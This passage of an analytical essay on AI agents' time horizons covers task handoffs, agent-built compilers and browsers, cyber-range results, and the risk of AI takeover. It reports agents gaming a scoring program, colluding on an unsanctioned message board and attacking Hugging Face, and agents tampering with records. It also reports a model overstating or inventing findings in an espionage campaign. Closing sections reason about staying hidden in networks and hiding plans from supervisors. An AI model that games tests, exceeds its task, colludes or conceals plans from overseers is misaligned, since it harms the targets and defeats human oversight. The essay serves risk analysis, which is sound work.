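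These systems are older than today's leading agents, and most of the runs had at most a few dozen steps. Human annotators had marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than they did. The paper cites a separate study of 1,794 runs by coding agents that found the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

In 72% of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

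In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company directory, then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

The information needed to catch these errors was often available, so checkpoints could have stopped many of the runs from failing. But the checkpoints would have had to compare the agents' beliefs with the evidence, not just save the work so the agents could return to it. Restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

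This weakens the chain count, because the calculations in the last section assumed that an agent returning to a saved position has a fresh chance of success. Intruders who chose the wrong employee's account in the second week would need a checkpoint that could reveal the bad choice and a way to reverse it.

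## Whether work holds together when it is handed from one piece to the next

An agent starting a new session avoids the clutter of a long one, but it has only the notes from earlier sessions to work from. Suppose a new agent takes over the invented intrusion in the tenth week. The easiest thing to pass on is the current state: which machines the attackers control, which passwords still work and what software they have written. The new agent also needs a list of what has already failed and a goal stated precisely enough to tell progress from activity. It needs the reasons for earlier choices. If the attackers have left a server alone for two months because it might be a trap, that will look like an oversight unless someone recorded the reason. The agent also needs enough sense of the whole operation to notice when its own piece no longer fits.

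A program can copy the current state of the work exactly, and a careful worker can list failed attempts. The reasons for choices get lost more often, because people seldom write them down until somebody questions them. Cotra doubts that task lists can fully capture a sense of the whole project. Human teams fill these gaps by asking a colleague, but an agent that starts with only the files can't.

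### Notes, shared files and managers

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project that relied almost entirely on notes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. No agent managed the others. Each session started with no memory of earlier work, read the project's progress files, and claimed a task by writing a small text file to keep other agents from taking it. It then did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's, and ended.

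The sixteen agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. If they all worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. They read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or roughly a million read and 70,000 written per session.

An agent stuck on a bug would often list failed approaches in the notes, so the next agent didn't have to repeat them. But agents also kept writing code that already existed elsewhere in the project, as people do when they know only their own part of it. Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticise the overall design. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones.

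Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a similar arrangement with more agents, and it failed. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank chose tasks through a shared file, which they locked while updating it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let an agent write to the file if no other agent had changed it since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project kept changing without making progress.

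A checkpoint on each piece wouldn't catch this failure, because every one of those small changes could be correct. The compiler project probably avoided it because a long list of failing tests showed every agent what remained to be done, which is part of a manager's job.

Cursor divided its agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes starting sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task and ignored the rest. At the end of each cycle, the judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. This solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of agents work on the same code at once.

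Cursor's system still had problems. Planners failed to wake up when their tasks were complete, some agents ran far too long, and the system needed regular fresh starts to stop agents from drifting off the goal. Cursor also tried an agent whose only job was to control quality and settle conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it delayed more work than it helped. This complicates counting a months-long step as a chain of short tasks, because that count depends on somebody checking the pieces, and an independent checker that every piece must pass through can slow down the whole team.

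### What tests did for the compiler and the browser

Carlini left most of the compiler's design to the agents but set an exact goal. The agents had to write the compiler from scratch, make it compatible with the standard compiler GCC, and have it compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for several kinds of processor. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the surrounding set-up. Carlini warns that the program judging the work must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

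Running every test took hours, so the agents could choose to run a fixed random sample of 1% or 10% of them, with a different sample for each agent. With the 10% option, each agent had a 90% chance of missing a fault that only one test could reveal, but there was an 81% chance that at least one of the sixteen agents had that test in its sample. Quick, partial checks can therefore work fairly well across a team, provided that someone runs them often enough to find a fault before others build on it.

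For most of the project, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different failing test. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which either works or doesn't. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. By METR's rule this was now a single task, and sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini made the work divisible again by using GCC as a known-correct compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in the rest, and further tests could narrow it down. For example, if one of 1,000 suspect files was bad, halving the suspects each time would find it in ten tests. Agents could now work on different bugs in different files, though they needed another technique for pairs of files that failed only in combination.

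The model and the kernel stayed the same through this change. The longest unsplittable piece shrank because someone found a better test, so its length depends on what the workers can check. But a person devised the test, and it required a finished compiler that already did the job correctly. Someone breaking into an unfamiliar company has no correct version of the operation to compare with their own.

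The finished compiler had 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000, built a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of most test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and found that it resembled a "competent textbook implementation", according to Simon Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none. One small part of the kernel's start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took more than 60, so it hands that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and mostly failed, because the fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

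Even with good tests, the model's own ability mattered. Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about five hours, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, produced one that could. Cotra thinks a person would need weeks or months for such a job, far longer than either model's horizon.

Cursor's planner and worker agents spent close to a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said it "kind of works". Willison, in comments reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), noted a garbled tab name and a Google homepage that looked mostly right apart from plain buttons and a huge stray plus sign. He had earlier predicted that someone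 would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and called the existing public tests for browsers the "cheat code".

Lin mentions the judge agent but no such tests for the browser, and this vaguer check may be why the browser's success is harder to state. In another Cursor project, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one software framework to another. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful human review. In both companies' projects, agents got furthest on work that a program could score, but the projects also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of testing.

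### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team of agents worked in mathematics, which has the strictest checking. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether this was possible for roughly 90 years. The agents needed about 88 hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives their number as 10,000.

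This bears on Cotra's argument because a hard conjecture was Cotra's only example of a task that might really take a year. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI's agents took less than four days, so the calendar time for even this kind of work can shrink greatly.

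The agents may not have divided the proof into short pieces. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. That is eight or nine messages a second across the team, but only about 270 per agent, with some 48,000 tokens written for every message. The agents evidently did a lot of work on their own between messages. They also ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls a step change, and its horizon in mathematics may be far longer than 40 hours. Someone who counts long work as one task could say that the model had simply become able to do a task that long.

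After the 88 hours, another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every logical step. This check guaranteed the final result, but because it came at the end, it can't explain how the agents kept bad work from spreading along the way. Part of the explanation may be that mathematics allows unusually clean handoffs. An agent that receives a correctly proved statement can use it without most of the background a handoff normally has to include, such as who proved it, what else they tried or why they chose that route.

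OpenAI also set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. A team that attempts several problems can succeed by solving any one of them, but a step in a catastrophe scenario usually depends on one particular thing succeeding.

Credit is also in dispute. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had fallen, and Buckmaster asked whether its model had learned from drafts that the pair had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the model did get a central idea that way, the agents did less of the hardest part in those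 88 hours than they appear to have done.

### Work without a quick test

Coding and mathematics also suit the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can score each attempt. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the method is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

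METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, reports tests of work of that sort. The models did badly at designing evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgments about quality that the model can't confirm by running something, though neither is long in the way that rebuilding a compiler is.

Results from inside OpenAI show a similar divide. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarises the success rates OpenAI published two months later. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex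 coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Without human help, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

That last figure puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work at perhaps two or three hours, against about 40 on METR's tasks. This gap is far wider than Redwood Research's factor of two or three. It is wider still at 80% success, where Naam calculates that the 26.7-hour horizon projected from benchmarks is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible or badly described, which would lower success rates at every task length. Even so, a chain made of ordinary research work would need much shorter pieces than one made of METR's tasks.

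Where no quick test exists, a manager has to rely on what the workers report. Carlini points out that even with tests, it is easy to see them pass and assume the job is done, which it rarely is. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to take shortcuts and to stop earlier than GPT-5.2.

An agent that continues its own work may still see the raw numbers, but after a handoff the next agent may see only the write-up. If a manager accepts pieces based on these write-ups, accepting a failed piece that was described as a success is a false acceptance, whether or not the agent that wrote it up meant to mislead.

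If an agent describes one failure in ten as a success and nobody looks further, the false acceptance rate is 10%, which leaves almost no chance of getting fifty pieces right. Rerunning the key result before accepting each piece would cut the rate to 1% if it caught nine in ten false reports. The compiler's tests did this automatically. In research, repeating a result can take as much work as producing it.

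An overstated result also makes the plan worse. A manager who reads that a weak approach is promising will assign more workers to it, and they may do careful, correct work on something that can't succeed.

### How much dividing the work slows it down

Even honest records take time to write and read. Two commentators discussed how much this matters in an online exchange about large software projects that agents had completed. One argued that the fair measure is a relay of successive workers, and that by this measure the agents' horizon on such projects might be a few days or a week instead of months. The other thought this reasonably likely but wanted a limit on cost, because they were interested in agents that do a job for between 1% and 100% of what people would charge.

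They agreed more than they disagreed. The second commentator said that a one-week horizon would mean much more on the relay measure than on METR's, since it might be enough to speed up AI research a lot, and that AI agents may become better than people at divided work because they quickly absorb a complicated situation if someone has written it down clearly. The first replied that the slowdown on projects like these might be modest even with fairly short horizons, but would be much worse under older proposals to cut thinking into far smaller fragments. Agents with short horizons would be strong on work that divides easily and weak at learning on the job, so people would stay closely involved for longer.

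Neither gave a figure for the slowdown, but a simple calculation shows that it depends on how quickly the reading builds up. Suppose people do the 2,000-hour intrusion in 40-hour shifts, and each newcomer reads the whole record first. If every 100 hours of progress adds one hour of reading, the early shifts lose almost no time and the last ones lose nearly 20 hours each. The relay then needs 69 shifts instead of 50, which is tolerable. If every 100 hours adds two hours of reading, the relay never finishes, because reading takes up almost the entire shift as progress approaches 2,000 hours.

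With a reading share of c, a project done in shifts of T hours cannot get past T/c hours of progress. At 1%, the limit for 40-hour shifts is 4,000 hours. So if every worker has to know everything, the required horizon grows in proportion to the project, and dividing the work only delays reaching the limit. The limit disappears if each worker can read a small part of the record and safely ignore the rest. Software is designed to let people work this way, and Lin found that new agents could still understand Cursor's browser well enough to make progress when it had a million lines.

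Other work may be hard to split into pieces that can be handed off. Soon after METR's first paper, the research group Epoch AI argued that real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate, using email as an example. A language model can write a good message in seconds, but it also needs context that a person has built up over months. To answer an email about a possible job, it would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what two people said in an unrecorded conversation.

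The chain argument also wrongly implies, as Epoch AI pointed out, that an AI system able to do any one-second task could run the whole economy, since every job consists of one-second actions. Such a system would fail partly because each action depends on so much context. It is also hard to tell which of thousands of actions caused a bad result, and so which piece to repeat.

The email examples are less convincing when agents do a whole project themselves, because they can save everything they say to one another in a file. The examples still apply when other people hold the missing context. In the hypothetical intrusion, the attackers could record every action they take and still not know what the company's security staff said to each other over lunch.

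### Whether the plan is the longest piece

Cotra guessed that dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Both software projects spread the planning over many short sessions, and neither needed a single agent to plan for anything like that long. Carlini's agents had no overall planner and usually worked on the next most obvious problem. Cursor's staff had expected a fixed plan to be too rigid, since the right way to divide a large project isn't clear at the start. Their planners added tasks as they went.

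But people did some of it. Carlini watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He also devised the comparison with GCC when the work could no longer be split among the agents. Cursor's staff experimented extensively with instructions before their agents cooperated and stayed focused. An AI system working without human help would have to do all this itself, and the results of METR's evaluation-design task suggest that models are still poor at it.

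Planning therefore probably doesn't set the required horizon for work with an outside standard, such as a compiler that must match GCC. Workers can see from the tests what remains to be done, and the longest piece may take no more than a few days. When workers have to discover the standard as they go, planning may well be what stops them. But the difficulty is at least as much a matter of judgment as of length, since an agent could keep coding competently for 334 hours and be no better at choosing what to code.

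The October 2027 date for a two-month planning task assumes that planning improves as fast as coding. METR added judgment tasks to its measurements only in November 2026, so forecasters don't yet have a trend to extend.

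## Intrusion and takeover steps: where checkpoints exist and where they do not

The agents that built a compiler could test whether their work was right. An intruder in a company's network can usually tell whether an action worked, because a password either opens an account or doesn't, but rarely learns whether anyone noticed. Defenders who spot an intruder may keep quiet for days while they work out how far the intrusion has spread. A checkpoint that tests only whether the last action worked would then accept work that has already exposed the intruder.

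In the invented intrusion, the attackers can safely repeat any work they do on their own machines, such as writing software. Other steps are much riskier. An employee who becomes suspicious of a message may warn everyone else in the company. When the attackers finally alter the company's product, its engineers may find the change and uncover the whole operation.

The outcome may therefore depend on a small share of the hours. An agent with even odds of success on each attempt has a 0.9% chance of finishing all fifty pieces if one failed attempt in ten is fatal. If only ten of the pieces carry that risk and the agent can safely repeat the others, its chance rises to 39%.

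How often a failed attempt alerts anyone also depends on the defender. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents against a test copy of its own systems. One basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. Attackers might be able to retry many times against a company that relies on a tool like that.

### Risks that grow with calendar time

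Some risks of detection depend on how long the attackers stay, however little they do. Suppose the company has a 2% chance each week of finding them through a routine audit or a tip from another victim. Over 26 weeks, they have a 59% chance of staying hidden, whether they work for 60 hours or 2,000. To have at least even odds of lasting six months, they would need to keep the weekly risk below about 2.6%.

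A count of working hours does not include the risk of discovery. Agents that did the 2,000 hours of work in two weeks would cut that risk to 4% if no part of the step had to wait for someone else, but part of it has to wait for the company's quarterly release.

Saved access can also lapse because, unlike a programmer's saved files, it depends on accounts and machines that belong to someone else. The company may change a password or replace a server without knowing that an intruder was relying on it. If there is a 5% chance of this each week, saved access has a 51% chance of still working after a 13-week wait. A second, independent way in raises the chance that at least one survives to 76%, but also gives the defenders something else to find. If both are lost, going back to the last checkpoint means breaking in again, perhaps after the company has fixed the original weakness.

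An attacker's access to a system sometimes outlasts the attack, and an incomplete clean-up leaves the next attacker a checkpoint to start from. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using the progress a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. It warns that agents may be able to do the same at organisations that only partly repair their systems after an attack.

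### Simulated networks with many stages

AISI has built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which an agent must complete a long series of dependent steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack on this network has 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

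In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower and got stuck in the part involving ordinary office systems.

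If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean a 96.3% chance of completing each step, and a 60% rate would mean 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate of the whole chain.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview kept getting further with more tokens, right up to that limit, and AISI expects that it would have improved with a higher one. This fits a setting where an agent can keep trying things at little cost. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

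Some models stall even with more tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares downloadable models with those that only their developers control. One downloadable model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from lacking the skill for a particular step or from poor planning over a long operation. The cause matters for how to count the work, because a model that lacks one skill might finish with a better model's help on that step, while a model that loses track of the operation would need a longer horizon or better records.

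The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were also easier than real targets. Nobody was defending them, the agents weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alerts, and every attempt began with access to the network. AISI could also start each attempt from a fresh copy, so an agent with a 30% chance per run would have a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs. A real company could learn from the failed attempts and make later ones harder.

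AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off for the tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

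These results show that agents can find their way through a better-protected network without human help. They are weaker evidence of reliability over a longer chain. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 attempts, and at that rate it would have only an 8% chance of completing ten such operations in a row.

### What single-task horizons would have predicted

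AISI also measures time horizons on separate cybersecurity tasks, each testing a narrower set of skills. It measures them at 80% reliability and normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months.

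Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could barely measure their time horizons. The longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Judging by results like these, the models should have succeeded far more often on The Last Ones. Suppose their true success rate on ten-hour tasks was 95%. Their chance of success at 20 hours would then be about 92% on METR's curve, or 90% with a constant hazard rate. But GPT-5.5 finished the range in only three of ten attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in six, despite having up to forty times as many tokens. An agent with a 90% chance per attempt would succeed in six or fewer of ten attempts only about 1% of the time.

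The chain of dependent steps was therefore probably harder than a single task of the same length. However, six long tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the whole collection. The 20-hour figure for the range is also an estimate, and much of the gap would disappear if the attack took an expert 60 hours.

Other tests show a similar pattern. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that required a whole attack. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automated system for building ranges and a set of 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. Leading agents were much better at gaining early access than at continuing through several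 machines.

Better software around a model can close some of this gap. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models in tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen. With software that kept it on task, helped it recover from failures and linked its actions together, the model rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher.

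### Where people decided in the 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers in a real campaign have already divided intrusions into small jobs for an AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack organisations around the world. The law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, puts the number of targets at about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

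The attackers' software split the work into technical steps and gave them to Claude. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the result as "thousands of small, plausible security tasks". The attackers had told Claude it was working for a security firm, and each task looked like normal defensive work. Dividing the operation therefore made it easier to carry out and hid its purpose from the company that supplied the model.

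The attackers used AI for most of the labour, but people set the objectives and limits and made the main decisions between stages. According to Anthropic, people approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of which data to take. At these checkpoints, a mistake could have serious consequences and no program could score the decision.

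The attackers needed these checkpoints because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. A password is easy to test, so the next checkpoint can catch that kind of error. Claims that the stolen files are important or that the defenders have noticed nothing are much harder to test.

Having many targets also made success easier. If each intrusion had a 10% chance of succeeding, the attackers would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, but only a 10% chance against any particular company.

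In a later analysis, Anthropic gave this campaign the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale. Anthropic expects the software attackers build to chain stages together to become a better sign of danger than the individual techniques they ask a model for. This supports counting much of an intrusion as a chain, though people were still part of the chain in this case.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

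No person approved the stages when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting known software weaknesses. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat.

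Later agents built extensively on earlier work. The agent that started the message board gave its research notes to a newcomer with the same task. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the newcomer had a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work from it, sometimes through other agents.

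The attack also advanced through a series of handoffs. One agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the result and shared it. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to build on it. Later that day, a different agent ran its own programs on the servers, and others used this to move further into the company's systems. The reproduction served as a checkpoint because it gave the other agents evidence beyond the first agent's report.

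METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. One reason is that agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A failure that would have ended a lone agent's whole effort often ended only one agent's run, and the group kept what that agent had learned.

But the agents also picked up a false assumption from the shared records, and none of them tested it. Within four hours, they had found a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They believed the scoring program would reject an answer if the record showed they had cheated, so they spent days looking for a way around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the answers would have been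 accepted.

The group also depended on a few coordinators. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central attack coordinator METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR attributes the fall partly to these runs ending and partly to the lack of useful results about the scoring program. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents did not achieve their main aim in the period METR studied, and METR can't say how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

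### What days of activity leave open

The agents had a working way into Hugging Face for only about two days. If attackers had a 2% risk of being discovered each week, their chance of being discovered would be 0.6% over two days and 41% over six months. The incident was therefore a poor test of risks that grow with calendar time.

It was also a poor test of staying hidden. The agents tampered with their own records, but Greenblatt notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool a scoring program, and hundreds of them attacked the same company at once. An AI system trying to stay hidden in a network for months would have to be far more careful, which would remove some of the advantage of using hundreds of agents.

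The espionage campaign was more deliberate, but people chose the targets and decided when to go further. We can't tell from either case whether AI agents could, without human help, keep access to a defended network for months, replace access they had lost and revise their plan as the defenders reacted. Public reports are also a biased sample because they cover only operations that someone discovered, and a successful operation of this kind might still be secret.

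### Coordinated attacks on many targets

A takeover or mass-casualty scenario might not require anyone to stay hidden in one network for so long. The commenter who proposed the "irreducible time horizon" thought that coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world could plausibly kill 100 million people without any especially long task. Much of the work would be similar attacks on separate targets, which would count as many short tasks under METR's rule.

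The commenter listed four main obstacles for the AI systems of 2025: programming skill, the ability to make a reasonable plan and follow it without blundering, access to enough unmonitored computing power, and alignment, meaning whether the system would be willing to carry out the attacks. The commenter expected planning to depend most on time horizons, but would not have been very surprised if a model capable of the attacks was still unreliable at one-day AI research tasks. They considered the scenario very unlikely in the near term.

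The obstacles look different after the events of 2026. The results on Zero Energy suggest that programming skill is a much weaker barrier than it was. The Hugging Face agents coordinated an attack over several days, though they followed a mistaken plan. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so training can't be relied on to prevent this behaviour. The third obstacle weakened least, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and their part in the attack ended when their runs did.

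Coordination also brings back some of the risks of a long operation. Suppose the attackers have to hold access to 100 organisations for four weeks, and each organisation has a 1% chance per week of discovering them. They would lose access to about four organisations on average, which might not matter. But the chance that none of the 100 discovers them is only 2%. If the first victim quickly warns the others and they know what to look for, one discovery could end the whole operation.

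The case for counting a series of intrusions as many short tasks is strongest if the discovery of one doesn't expose the others. It is weaker if defenders share information or if the attacks must all happen at once. Someone also has to choose the targets and set the timing. If that requires weeks of connected judgment, it may be the longest task even when each attack takes a day.

### A hidden plan under supervision

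Other takeover scenarios require AI systems to work for people for months while secretly pursuing their own aim. These scenarios are the strongest case for counting a step as one task, because concealment interferes with everything that allows a long step to be done as a chain of short tasks.

Good handoffs need clear records, but supervisors might read the records of a secret plan. An AI system also can't safely check whether its supervisors suspect it, because it can't ask them and any attempt to find out may make them suspicious. If they discover the plan, the system may not get another attempt, since the developer can shut down every copy or retrain the model.

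Dividing the work into many sessions also gives supervisors more chances to notice something. If each session has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan, the chance that the plan is still secret after 10,000 sessions is 37%. A group of 1,200 agents, each running one session a day, would complete 10,000 sessions in just over eight days.

On the other hand, a hidden aim may not need to be remembered. Training gives every copy of a model much the same tendencies, so each new session could start with the same aim without any notes. The Hugging Face incident, which didn't require any one agent to stay loyal to a plan for months, provides some evidence for this. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. METR found that they expected the attack to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to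 help other agents.

Two copies with the same aim may still get in each other's way unless they have either a private record of what each has done or a plan so obvious that each would arrive at it independently. The message board was such a record. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May, though METR did not investigate that earlier period. But the board also gave investigators a detailed account of what the agents had done. Whether a hidden plan needs a long horizon depends largely on whether AI systems can keep records that other copies can read but their supervisors can't.

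The table compares four kinds of step. The lengths are rough judgments, and only the first row has support from repeated tests of complete attacks.

| Kind of step | Longest unsplittable piece | Quality of checking | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a weakly defended network | Probably hours, and less than the 20 hours of the whole range | Good: the agent can see whether it has gained access | Low: mainly time and tokens |
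| Staying hidden in a defended network for months | Perhaps weeks, or longer if notes can't convey what the defenders suspect | Good for access, poor for detection | High: one alert may end the operation |
| Attacking many organisations at the same time | Perhaps a day or more per target, and weeks for the overall plan | Good for each target, poor for the whole plan | Low if discoveries stay local, high if defenders share warnings |
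| Pursuing a hidden plan under supervision | Possibly the whole plan, unless copies share a private record | Very poor: testing for suspicion may cause it | Very high: the developer can retrain the model or shut down every copy |
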